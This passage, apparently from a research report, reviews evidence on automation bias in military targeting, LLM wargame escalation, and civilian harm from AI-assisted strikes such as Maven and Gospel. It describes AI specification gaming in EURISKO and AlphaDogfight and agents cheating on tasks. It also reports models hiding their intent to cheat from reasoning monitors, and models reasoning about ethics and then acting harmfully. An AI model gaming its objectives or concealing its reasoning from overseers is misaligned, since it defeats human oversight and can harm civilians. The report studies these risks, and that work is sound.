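Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and given what the robot was really doing, it was. Whether the participants were foolish depends on what they could reasonably believe about it. Suppose a person is right 72% of the time and thinks the robot is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. When the two disagree, the chance that the robot is right is

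(0.90 × 0.28) ÷ (0.90 × 0.28 + 0.72 × 0.10) = 78%

That person should change their answer. If the robot answers at random, the chance is only 28%, and they should keep their answer. The participants never learned whether their answers or the robot's were right, so they could not directly tell which kind of robot they had. Online, they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves.

The experiments had no human adviser for comparison, so they can't show that people defer to a machine more than they would to a colleague. Holbrook and colleagues also stress that the task does not resemble real military target identification. The experiments do show how easily an adviser can sway people who are unsure and have nothing to check the advice against.

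### Israeli personnel and a copy of a real targeting system

A much larger military experiment seems to show the opposite. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a detailed replica of an AI targeting system. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when expected collateral damage was high.

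One of the researchers was Yahli Shereshevsky, who with Yuval Shany defended the soldier's freedom not to shoot. Shereshevsky (2026) explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

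This is the best evidence against the assumption that military personnel will approve whatever a machine recommends, because the participants had military experience and the system looked like one that armed forces use. But the experiment compared advice from a machine with advice from an officer, and people could trust the machine less than the officer while still trusting it too much. Approving fewer of the machine's strikes is also not necessarily a mistake, since the extra caution could save civilians if some of its targets are wrong.

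### Why the results differ

The three main experiments measured different things:

| Experiment | What people had to decide | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | Is this aircraft friendly or hostile? | Switching to a wrong answer, as a share of all easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% (cadets), 9.0% (public) |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Did this image carry an enemy or a civilian symbol? | Changing an answer, as a share of trials in which the robot disagreed | 58.3% (laboratory), 67.3% (online) |
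| *Black Box Warfare* | Should this strike go ahead? | Approval of strikes on software's advice compared with officers' advice | Lower approval with software |

Much of the gap between Kahn's results and Holbrook's comes from how the researchers counted. Excluding trials in which nobody could make the mistake, the public may have made it around a third of the time in the aircraft task, compared with about 60% in the robot experiments. The rest of the gap is probably due to the evidence participants had. Those in the aircraft task had a guide to the three features, while Holbrook's had only a fading memory of a symbol. Confidence made a clear difference in Holbrook's laboratory experiment, where people who kept their answer had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who gave way to the robot.

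People asked to approve a strike also have the cautious option of refusing. In an identification task, neither answer is safe, because calling a hostile aircraft friendly can lead to deaths too. This difference may explain part of the Israeli result, particularly where many civilians were at risk.

According to the abstract quoted in the chapter *Algorithm aversion*, Logg and colleagues found that people's preference for algorithms weakened when they chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. Experienced targeting officers might therefore be less likely than students to follow machine advice, whether it is good or bad.

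All of these experiments were also short. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An officer who has used a reliable system for months may check it less than a student who uses it for ten rounds. Error rates in the laboratory could therefore be lower than those in the field with the reliable systems that armed forces most want to buy.

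### What officers say they trust

Surveys of military attitudes reach more senior people than most of these experiments, but they measure opinions. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them aged 36 to 55. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI system in a fictional war and rated their trust in it. The descriptions varied in nine ways, including the system's purpose, precision and independence, the number of civilians killed, and who regulated it. This method, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature matters when people judge several at once.

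The officers trusted AI most when it was highly precise, left some control to people, and worked under international regulation. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. The officers trusted AI more for gathering intelligence or protecting troops than for strikes. They also considered civilian and military deaths and the AI's contribution to the mission. These are sensible priorities, but the sample was small. The Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* reports nearly a hundred usable responses and says this convenience sample does not represent the armed forces.

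The trust that officers report in a survey may not predict what they do. Lushenko (2023) warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers can approve systems they do not trust. This is hard to reconcile with the later article's definition of trust as the decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. Officers may have other reasons to use a system, such as an order, a shortage of staff or the fear of falling behind an enemy.

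The experiments give mixed evidence on whether people's stated views of AI predict how they respond to its advice. As a group, West Point cadets were more sceptical than the public that AI is more accurate than people, and wrong advice misled them less. But among individuals, attitudes to AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice. In Holbrook's experiments, people who rated the robot as intelligent changed their answers more often. However, they gave those ratings after the task, so some may have been justifying what they had just done.

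*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) shows a clearer mismatch. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a simulated command centre with either a talking robot or a human adviser. They then faced a dilemma with five options, ranging from the death of all the soldiers and no civilians (about 6 million deaths) to the death of all the civilians and no soldiers (about 4 million deaths). The three options in between divided the deaths between the two groups.

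After making a first choice, the cadets received written advice from their adviser to minimise total deaths. About 48% then moved towards an option that killed more civilians, and the rate was almost the same among cadets with a robot adviser (20 of 41) as among those with a human one (10 of 21). Yet several cadets in the robot group wrote that a machine could not be a moral guide ("I do not trust the morals of a computer," one explained), and some of them resisted the advice for that reason.

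The adviser then gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their choice, 28 changed it again. About a third of all the cadets ended with an option that protected civilians more than their first choice did, and only one ended with an option that protected them less.

The advice gave the cadets no new facts, so it seems to have worked by drawing attention to one of the values at stake. No group answered the question three times without advice, so some of the change in the cadets' answers may have come from being asked again. The advice also came in the same order each time, so it is impossible to tell whether the appeal to protect civilians was more persuasive or just more recent.

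### Remedies for misplaced trust

The experiments with aircraft and robots both required people to write down their own judgment before seeing the machine's advice, and many still changed their answers. Writing down a judgment first might help a commander resist a machine's suggestion, but these experiments can't show whether it does, because neither included a comparison group that saw the advice immediately. They do show that this step isn't enough when people are unsure of their first answer.

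Better evidence for this kind of remedy comes from civilian life. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals, in which Buçinca and colleagues reduced over-trust with cognitive forcing functions, steps that make people think before they accept advice. Examples include making people wait and deliberate before they see the advice, or showing it only when they ask. Holbrook and colleagues think such steps might also help with decisions to kill, but choosing a meal is much easier than judging a strike, and people usually know something about food already.

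The case for training rests mainly on the difference between the cadets and the public. That comparison can't separate what West Point taught its cadets from the kind of people it admits. To test a course properly, researchers would have to assign some officers to it at random and compare their mistakes with those of officers who had not taken it. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a little knowledge of AI could make people easier to sway, so a short introduction might do harm. The study didn't test this directly, since nobody in it received any training.

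Explanations had the clearest effect on military personnel in the Israeli experiments, where more detail closed the gap between software and human officers. The abstract of *Black Box Warfare* adds that explanations encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. Explanations are a good remedy for unjustified suspicion of machines, but they may not remedy automation bias, since they can make a bad recommendation more convincing. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations which are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. That research also supports designs that get people to check the advice for themselves. To help with this, an explanation has to point to something the officer can check, such as the original photograph or the age of the map.

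These studies provide little evidence on whether more time helps. In the aircraft task, people changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds, but difficulty depended on both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was hidden, so the effect of time alone is unclear. In the robot experiments, people could look at the unmarked image for as long as they liked while making their first judgment, but the image no longer contained the answer, so they could not use the extra time to check their judgment.

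### The untested case: a lawful plan that does harm

Nearly all of these experiments test whether people can tell a right recommendation from a wrong one when the researchers already know the answer, such as whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile, or which of two symbols an image contained. The strike on the drainage pump differs because an officer who checked every fact on the screen would find no error.

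Participants in these experiments did not have to find a plan that obeys every stated rule and still does serious harm, and there appears to be no published study in which they did. *Black Box Warfare* comes close in one respect, because its participants had to decide whether to approve strikes and could see the expected collateral damage. They were most cautious when that figure was high. A plan like the pump strike would show zero expected collateral damage, so people might approve it without the caution that protected civilians in the experiment.

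Tossell and colleagues come closer to the moral question because their dilemma has no agreed answer. But they told the cadets how many people would die under each option. The cadets had to decide how much those deaths mattered, whereas the commander first has to discover that the villagers are in danger.

Software may also leave out the best option, so that people never see it. *The Triage Trap*, a 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, distinguishes such omissions from automation bias, in which someone gives too much weight to an option on the screen. Every participant in the aircraft task could see both possible answers, so that experiment could not test the effect of missing options.

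Harm can also build up across many strikes. Shereshevsky compares a staff that finds a hundred lawful targets in a year with an AI system that produces fifty in a day. The argument is theoretical, and these experiments can't test it because they measure responses to one recommendation at a time.

An armed force could study the problem with a planning exercise in which officers review plans that all pass the legal checks and casualty thresholds. Some of the plans would cause serious harm that the estimates leave out, but that officers could discover by reading a map of the water system or calling an engineer. The researchers would tell a randomly chosen half of the officers that a machine wrote the plans, and tell the rest that a colleague did. They could also vary whether officers write their own plan first, and whether a prompt asks them who else depends on the target. The exercise would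 also need unfamiliar but harmless plans, to distinguish officers who understand the harm from those who reject anything unfamiliar.

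## What AI systems do in games, war simulations and planning trials

An officer's ability to catch lawful but harmful plans matters more if machines often propose them. There are no public records of what military planning software proposes in wartime, so most of the evidence comes from games, simulated crises and planning exercises, where researchers can record every choice. Machines in these settings find ways to win that defeat the purpose of a rule. There is much less evidence on whether they would do the same with rules that protect civilians.

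### EURISKO and AlphaDogfight

In 1981, Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, won a national tournament of the science-fiction game Traveller with a fleet that his program, EURISKO, had helped design. Each player had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on warships, which had to follow detailed design rules. EURISKO varied the designs, ran simulated battles between them and kept the rules of thumb that seemed to work. Most opponents brought about 20 large ships. Lenat brought 96, most of them slow and armed with many small weapons. George Johnson's 1984 article *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* describes the first battle, in which the opponent destroyed 50 of Lenat's ships but lost 19 of its own 20.

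The fleet obeyed every limit on cost and design but defeated their apparent purpose, which was to make players balance speed, armour and firepower as the builders of a real navy would. No admiral would plan to lose half a fleet in one battle, but the rules did not penalise players for losing crews.

The organisers changed the rules for 1982 to give more weight to a fleet's agility. Damaged ships slow a fleet down, so EURISKO's new plan was for the fleet to destroy its own damaged ships. This satisfied the agility rule, though probably not in the way the organisers had intended, and Lenat won again. The organisers said they would end the tournament if he won a third time, and he stopped entering.

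Lenat looked over EURISKO's results each morning and threw out bad ideas. He therefore reviewed the strange plans before they reached the tournament, but he was looking for plans that would win. He credited himself with about 60% of the first win and the program with 40%.

DARPA's AlphaDogfight contest was closer to real combat. In August 2020, AI pilots fought each other in simulated F-16s. The winner, built by a small company called Heron Systems, then fought an experienced F-16 pilot, who wore a virtual reality headset, and won 5–0. Simpson cited this series for its head-on gun attacks, in which two jets fly straight at each other and one fires just before they pass.

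The AI met the simulator's condition for winning by keeping its aircraft's nose on the opponent at close range until the gun had done enough damage. The training rules against head-on attacks are there to get both pilots home, but the simulated score didn't take that into account. The AI also received the other aircraft's exact position, which no pilot has in a real fight, so the 5–0 result probably exaggerates how well it would have done in the air.

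This gap is fairly easy to close, because a minimum distance between aircraft is a single number that engineers can add to the score. When DARPA let AI software fly a modified F-16 against a crewed one in 2023, safety pilots were on board and the jets came no closer than about 2,000 feet nose to nose. The organisers of the Traveller tournament had a harder job because they were trying to write a rule for what makes a fleet sensible.

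### Language models as heads of state

EURISKO's fleets and Heron's pilot each came from a search within one game. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can play any game described to them in words, and researchers have asked them to run countries in simulated crises.

When the US military first tried replacing human players in war games with computer models, play became more "rational" but nuclear use increased, according to *Human vs. Machine*, a 2024 paper by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues. In the paper's own experiment, 107 national security experts, in 21 teams, played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played the same game separately. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 13 about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 chose 8 about as often. In the first of the two moves, the models were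 more likely than the experts to escalate, and GPT-3.5 more often let a new AI weapon fire automatically. It made no significant difference whether the researchers described the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths.

In the same year, Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented countries. Most escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models in both experiments are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

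*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

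In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war happened three times. A model deliberately chose it once, and the game's random accidents escalated a lesser nuclear action the other two times. The models could also choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender, but none did.

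Deadlines seemed to strongly affect how GPT-5.2 played. It used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time in games without a deadline and every time in games with one. Its win rate against the other models rose from 0% to 75%. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the two effects, but testing only without deadlines would have made GPT-5.2 look much safer.

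One of these games resembles the problem of a plan that respects moral limits and still causes a disaster. On the final turn, GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign that it described as "strictly limited to military targets" and that explicitly avoided cities. An accident then turned the campaign into all-out nuclear war. Under the game's rules, nuclear-level actions had a 5% to 15% chance of going one to three steps further than the player intended. But GPT-5.2 added the restriction itself, since the game had no coded rule to protect civilians, and the game tracked territory and military forces, not civilian deaths.

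Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues at CSIS and the company Scale AI found much less nuclear use in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). They gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, short crisis scenarios with five possible responses. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, but chose to threaten their use in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

The two results are closer than they look, because Payne counted whole games and Jensen's team counted single answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so the two players together made about 31 decisions per game. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. The rest of the difference probably comes from the rivalry, the deadlines and the rules of Payne's game.

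The models' answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, with the options in a random order. In the crisis scenarios, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the questions. For 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff that queries a planning system only once therefore sees just one of the recommendations the system might have made.

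### Knowing the ethical answer and acting on it

A language model may answer questions about ethics well and still ignore ethics when it is trying to win a war. In *To Nuke or Not to Nuke*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) looked for this in Civilization V, a computer game in which players develop a country's economy, science, diplomacy and armed forces. A language model set the strategy, and simpler software moved the units. One of the model's many strategy settings controlled the software's use of nuclear weapons, from 0 (never) to 100 (whenever the tactical conditions were right), with a default of 50.

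The researchers started with 1,200 recorded playthroughs and selected 130 tense moments at which a model had either raised this setting by at least 10 points or put it at 80 or higher. They then gave each moment to 13 models, three times under each of eight prompts, which produced about 40,000 decisions. The eight prompts were all the combinations of three changes:

- a sentence asking the model to consider ethics, which named the harm nuclear weapons do to civilians
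- a statement that this was not a game and that its decisions had real consequences
- the removal of the written reasons for earlier decisions, which another model had usually written.

With the original prompt, the models raised the nuclear setting by between 0.4 and 7.4 points on average. Relative to that prompt, the sentence about ethics lowered the setting by 9.5 points, and removing the earlier reasons lowered it by 7.1. Telling the models that the consequences were real did not reliably lower it. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the ethics sentence lowered the setting by 22.5 points when used alone, but by only 3.1 when the model was also told that the consequences were real. Some escalation remained under every prompt.

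The models' written reasoning helps explain why. Explicit moral language appeared in fewer than 1% of cases without the sentence about ethics and in about 29% with it, though one model, MiniMax M2.7, never used such language. About half of the cases with moral reasoning also contained competing arguments about deterrence, and 39% contained competing arguments about desperate circumstances. One model wrote that using nuclear weapons would be "abhorrent" in the real world but was "a legitimate tactic" in the game. The setting tended to fall when a model treated the sentence about ethics as an order or a constraint, but not when the model merely acknowledged it.

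Chen and colleagues cite a similar result outside war games. Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave models goals that required a harmful act. Some models wrote about the ethics of the act and then carried it out, even when directly instructed not to.

A model's knowledge of ethics is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour here, and a planning system that passes an ethics exam could still recommend a harmful strike. The experiment also suggests that instructions have limits. In a pilot, a general request to consider ethics had little effect, so the researchers added the example about nuclear weapons and civilians. If models respond mainly to harms named in the prompt, an ethical instruction has the same weakness as a no-strike list, because it covers only the harms someone thought of beforehand.

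The study can't show how often models escalate in general, because the researchers chose moments when a model had already escalated. The setting also involves giving permission, which is one step removed from a launch. The instruction to consider ethics may have worked partly because it hinted at the answer the researchers wanted, so the 9.5-point drop may reflect obedience as much as moral judgment.

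*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gives a simpler example of how behaviour can depend on the form of a question. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the same decision appeared as a move in an academic game.

### Games that reward aggression

The games themselves may produce the aggression that researchers report. In Payne's game, territory shifted each turn towards the side that had escalated further, and a large enough lead ended the game. Under such rules, restraint often leads to defeat, as it did for GPT-5.2 when there was no deadline. The game in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* rewarded a launch even more directly. Only one side had nuclear weapons, using them won the game, and the other side could not retaliate.

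Payne replies that the same rules produced very different behaviour. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in one scenario, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, such as alerts and posturing. A second reply comes from Civilization V, where models raised the nuclear setting without anyone steering them towards it, even though players can also win through science, culture or diplomacy and nuclear weapons are only one late option among many.

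These replies show that the rules did not force the models to escalate, but the objection still applies to the rates. The 95% figure is not a reliable estimate of the chance that an AI adviser would recommend nuclear weapons in a real crisis.

The objection that the game rewarded aggression is much less reassuring when applied to planning software. Someone also writes the score for a military planner, and that score may reward destroyed targets and leave out people who lose their water supply. A game that rewards aggression is therefore a reasonable test of what a model does under that kind of score. Some human players might hold back anyway, but in most of Payne's games the models did not.

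### How much the prompt decides

Prompts can raise or lower escalation. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland. All eight models escalated more after a prompt that primed them for coercion, and language about law and self-determination strongly reduced escalation. Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated Rivera's experiment but asked the models for private thoughts about how to reduce risk, and escalation fell substantially. Jensen and colleagues found that models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. By comparison, adding sentences that stressed the danger to the country and mentioned a nuclear strike raised the rate by at most 8 points.

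The clearest case of a prompt producing restraint comes from George Mason University. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 wargame in which ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against 15 defence attachés and other senior officers from 12 NATO countries. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. The prompt penalised escalation according to the risk of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and instability at home. The AI never made a nuclear threat and stayed below the level of open conflict. Experts on Russia who reviewed the game thought the AI was calmer than the real Kremlin.

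The AI still applied pressure in other ways. It banned oil exports from the Arctic, released staged media footage and sent underwater drones to map weak points in seabed cables, all in ways Russia could deny. It also declared a "Scientific Safety Zone" around the platform, citing a 1974 treaty on safety at sea, but the Latvian attaché pointed out that the treaty doesn't provide for such zones.

The penalty on escalation seems to have shifted the AI towards actions less likely to trigger it. Wolfe counts this as a success rather than specification gaming, because the aim was to imitate Russia, which often behaves this way. But the same shift would be a problem for a planner who wrote the penalty to keep the peace. The result also comes from a single game with one fairly old model, and much of the model's behaviour may have come from text about Russia in its training data.

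Format also matters, because the multiple-choice questions Jensen and colleagues used leave out options such as consulting an ally. To check this, they repeated a sample of the questions with "None of the above" added. In the crisis scenarios, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Across all the scenarios, the alternatives the models proposed mostly combined or qualified the listed options, and only one included a nuclear element.

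It is therefore unsafe to apply a result from one set of prompts to another. The experiments are still relevant, because military systems also have prompts, and officers under pressure will write some of them in a hurry. Jensen and colleagues sensibly conclude that anyone using such a system should test it with its own instructions, documents and tools.

### Cheating by general-purpose agents

The war games mostly show what models do within the rules. Other tests measure specification gaming more directly by giving an AI agent a task and checking whether the agent completes it honestly or only makes it look complete.

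Even a low rate of cheating would matter in targeting. If an AI planner cheated in 1% of runs, a staff that used it to select a thousand targets in a day could expect about 10 of those selections to involve cheating. A rate measured on office or programming tasks may not apply to targeting software, so an armed force would have to measure the rate in its own software.

Reducing cheating without hiding it is also hard. For *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model stopped revealing the intention but kept cheating. Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have thought it had improved more than it had. The team advised against putting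 strong pressure of this kind on a model's written reasoning.

An armed force could run into the same problem if it trained a planner to avoid writing about civilian harm. The planner might mention harm less often but produce the same plans. Even without such training, explanations can leave out what influenced a decision. In the Civilization V experiment, removing the reasons for earlier decisions clearly changed what models did, but when those reasons were present, only about 6% of the reasoning that the researchers examined in detail mentioned them. Such omissions are a serious problem for an officer who has ten minutes and relies on the explanation on the screen.

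### The Air Force's planning trials

The US Air Force has tested machine-made plans in a series of Las Vegas exercises called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The exercises compared software from several companies with military staff working on the same kinds of problem.

| Trial | Task | How many options | How fast | How many were workable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Choose a weapon system for a known target | More than 6,000 for about 20 problems in an hour, from each of two companies | Under 10 seconds per recommendation | About the same share as for people; 70% in one case |
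| DASH 3, September 2025 | Propose a course of action | Several per problem | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people | 97% for the best tool, 48% for people |

The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that in DASH 2 the machine produced 6,000 options for 20 problems in one hour, or 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute on each option would need 100 hours to check them all. In practice, software would have to pick the few options that anyone looks at, so the measure it used to rank them would matter more than the officer's final choice.

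Some of the machines' plans were plainly wrong. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Robert Claude said that some plans proposed infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. An experienced officer should catch this kind of error, because it makes the plan fail at its own goal. Claude expected that people would have to check the plans "for the foreseeable future". He said the machine took 10 seconds per plan and a person took 16 minutes, which makes the machine about 100 times faster. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) gives a figure of about 400 times.

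*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), an official Air Force account of DASH 3, reports that experts judged 97% of the best tool's plans "viable and tactically valid", about twice the rate for human planners. The tools could account for fuel, timing, routes, risk and the mix of forces together.

There is good reason to doubt that machines are already twice as good as trained staff. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports that the organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, which people forgot but the software retained. The company that made the best tool had also cleaned up the data and rewritten the documents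 so that its software could use them.

The 97% is also the score of the best of several tools, and Henley gives no figure for the others. Picking the top scorer after the event tends to overstate how good it is, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. Staff had to simulate the weather by hand, so this trial was a weaker test for the mistake with the infrared weapons. Even so, the speed advantage is too large for these caveats to explain, and armed forces have an obvious reason to want it. DefenseScoop reports that another wargame in May 2026 again showed that AI tools could significantly improve the Air Force's command and control.

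Experts in DASH 3 judged whether a plan would work. The official accounts of DASH 2 and DASH 3 mention no measure of civilian harm. Proposing courses of action is only one of the 13 steps the Air Force lists for making an executable plan, so someone might check for civilian harm at another. But a plan to cut off an island town could count as "viable and tactically valid" at the proposal step.

### Tests with written limits

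Newer tests grade plans on whether they meet written standards as well as on their results. *MA-Bench* (2026), which measures how well language models plan military operations, notes that researchers judged an earlier planner, COA-GPT, by how its simulated battles turned out, not by whether its plans followed military doctrine. MA-Bench's score gives more weight to severe errors and allows a veto, so good work elsewhere can't make up for a disqualifying mistake.

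For *WARBENCH* (2026), three experts in military law turned broad legal principles into checklists. A language model uses these to grade each plan, including whether it identified the necessary constraints. This helps find plans that omit a rule, but the grader must keep strictly to the checklist, so it would pass a plan that satisfied every item and caused a harm that no item mentioned.

None of these trials has shown a plan that met coded limits on civilian harm but still defeated the purpose of those limits. EURISKO got around a rule meant to change how fleets fought, but no civilians were at stake. The head-on attacks in AlphaDogfight defeated a safety purpose, but nobody had coded a limit to serve it. In Payne's game, GPT-5.2 limited its own targets, and a random accident caused the disaster. The published accounts of the DASH trials don't describe any coded limits on civilian harm or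 any count of that harm.

This is weak evidence that such plans are rare, because a trial can't reveal harm that it doesn't measure. Diller and colleagues' trial of a simulated drone comes closest to a suitable test, but that drone failed visibly, by marking targets close to bystanders. A more capable planner might pass that test by keeping well away from people, or by choosing targets with nobody next to them, such as a water pump.

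## Civilian harm where AI-assisted targeting has been used

Outside groups try to count the civilians who die in air strikes, but armed forces rarely disclose which strikes involved AI. Most of what the public knows about its use comes from official announcements, anonymous soldiers, monitoring groups and a 2026 book, *Project Maven*, by the journalist Katrina Manson.

### Maven from drone video to the war with Iran

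The Pentagon started Project Maven to sort through drone video that it had too few analysts to watch. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars and The Intercept, dates the software's first use in war to December 2017, in Iraq, Syria and Somalia, based on Manson's reporting.

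Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the same investigation, reports that the software's first models had a detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. These figures don't separate missed objects from false alarms, and false alarms are more likely to lead to a wrongful strike.

A correct detection can also lead to civilian deaths. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi reports that Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. The attack killed two farm labourers and tore off the right arm of a third man, Barakat, who said his friends had been driving him home from work. The US military rejected his claim and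 never released the results of a second review. If this account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle but could not identify the people inside, and the vehicle might have passed unnoticed without it.

The United States has acknowledged killing one civilian in a group of strikes that it had publicly linked to AI. In February 2024 it attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said that machine learning had helped to find them. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) identified the victim as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres from a parked car when a strike hit the car. A military spokesperson first told the investigators that there was no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether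 this was one of the strikes the technology officer had described, which would leave little basis for the first answer.

The best-known comparison for Maven, in which a cell of about 20 people matched one with more than 2,000, comes from exercises. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the software in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which progressed from simple simulations to live fire at practice targets. The general in charge judged progress by the efficiency of targeting. The comparison is good evidence that the software saves labour, but it is not evidence about civilian harm, because no civilians live at the practice targets.

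Use of Maven then spread quickly. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 (CSIS) and more than 100,000 by September 2026 (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). CSIS describes the thousand targets of the first day against Iran as ten times what was possible before Maven. The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to a White House count reported by Klare. The White House said all were legitimate military targets, but news organisations documented the destruction of civilian buildings, most notoriously a school in Minab. There is no public figure for how many of the 13,000 targets Maven found or ranked, and how many it only displayed on a map.

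### Somalia before and after Maven

Somalia provides the only public before-and-after comparison. Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes there back to 2007. For Shabibi's investigation, it compared the two years up to December 2017, when Maven arrived at a base used by US special forces, with the two years that followed. Bot Mutiny gives the main figures, from which the deaths per strike follow:

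| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths tripled mainly because there were many more strikes. If strikes had stayed as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike accounts for about 19.

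The higher toll per strike is weak evidence that the strikes themselves changed. The reported fractions are consistent with 9 harmful strikes out of 64 and 32 out of 153, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time.

The increase in strikes is consistent with Maven's purpose of finding more targets faster. But shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and his administration loosened the requirement that commanders there have near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. The War Horse notes that the Obama administration had already widened the grounds for strikes in 2016, in the middle of the "before" period.

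The way deaths were recorded may also have changed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* explains that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. This change of organisation partway through the "after" period could affect how many deaths were recorded. The same source estimates that declared or likely US actions have killed 91 to 167 civilians since 2007. The minimum of 104 for these four years alone exceeds the low end of that range, so the two counts probably use different standards for attributing a strike to the United States.

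Official figures do not help check the comparison. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had admitted to only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of operations in Somalia. Yet in the first half of 2019 alone, the command's internal documents listed seven reports of attacks that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians.

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm. That is a fair reading of these numbers, but they aren't evidence that AI increased harm either. If Maven had cut deaths per strike by 20% while looser rules raised them by 65%, deaths per strike would have risen by 32%, which is what Airwars found.

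### Lavender, Gospel and home-tracking

Israel used AI on a much larger scale in Gaza after 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led militants killed more than 840 civilians and about 350 soldiers and security personnel. Three tools have drawn most of the attention.

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes places for the Israeli military to attack. A Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, describes software that searches intercepted communications, satellite images and social networks for tunnels, rockets and other military sites. An analyst vets each proposal, and a senior officer adds those that pass to a "target bank". Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year and the machine generated 100 a day. In November 2023 the military announced that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets.

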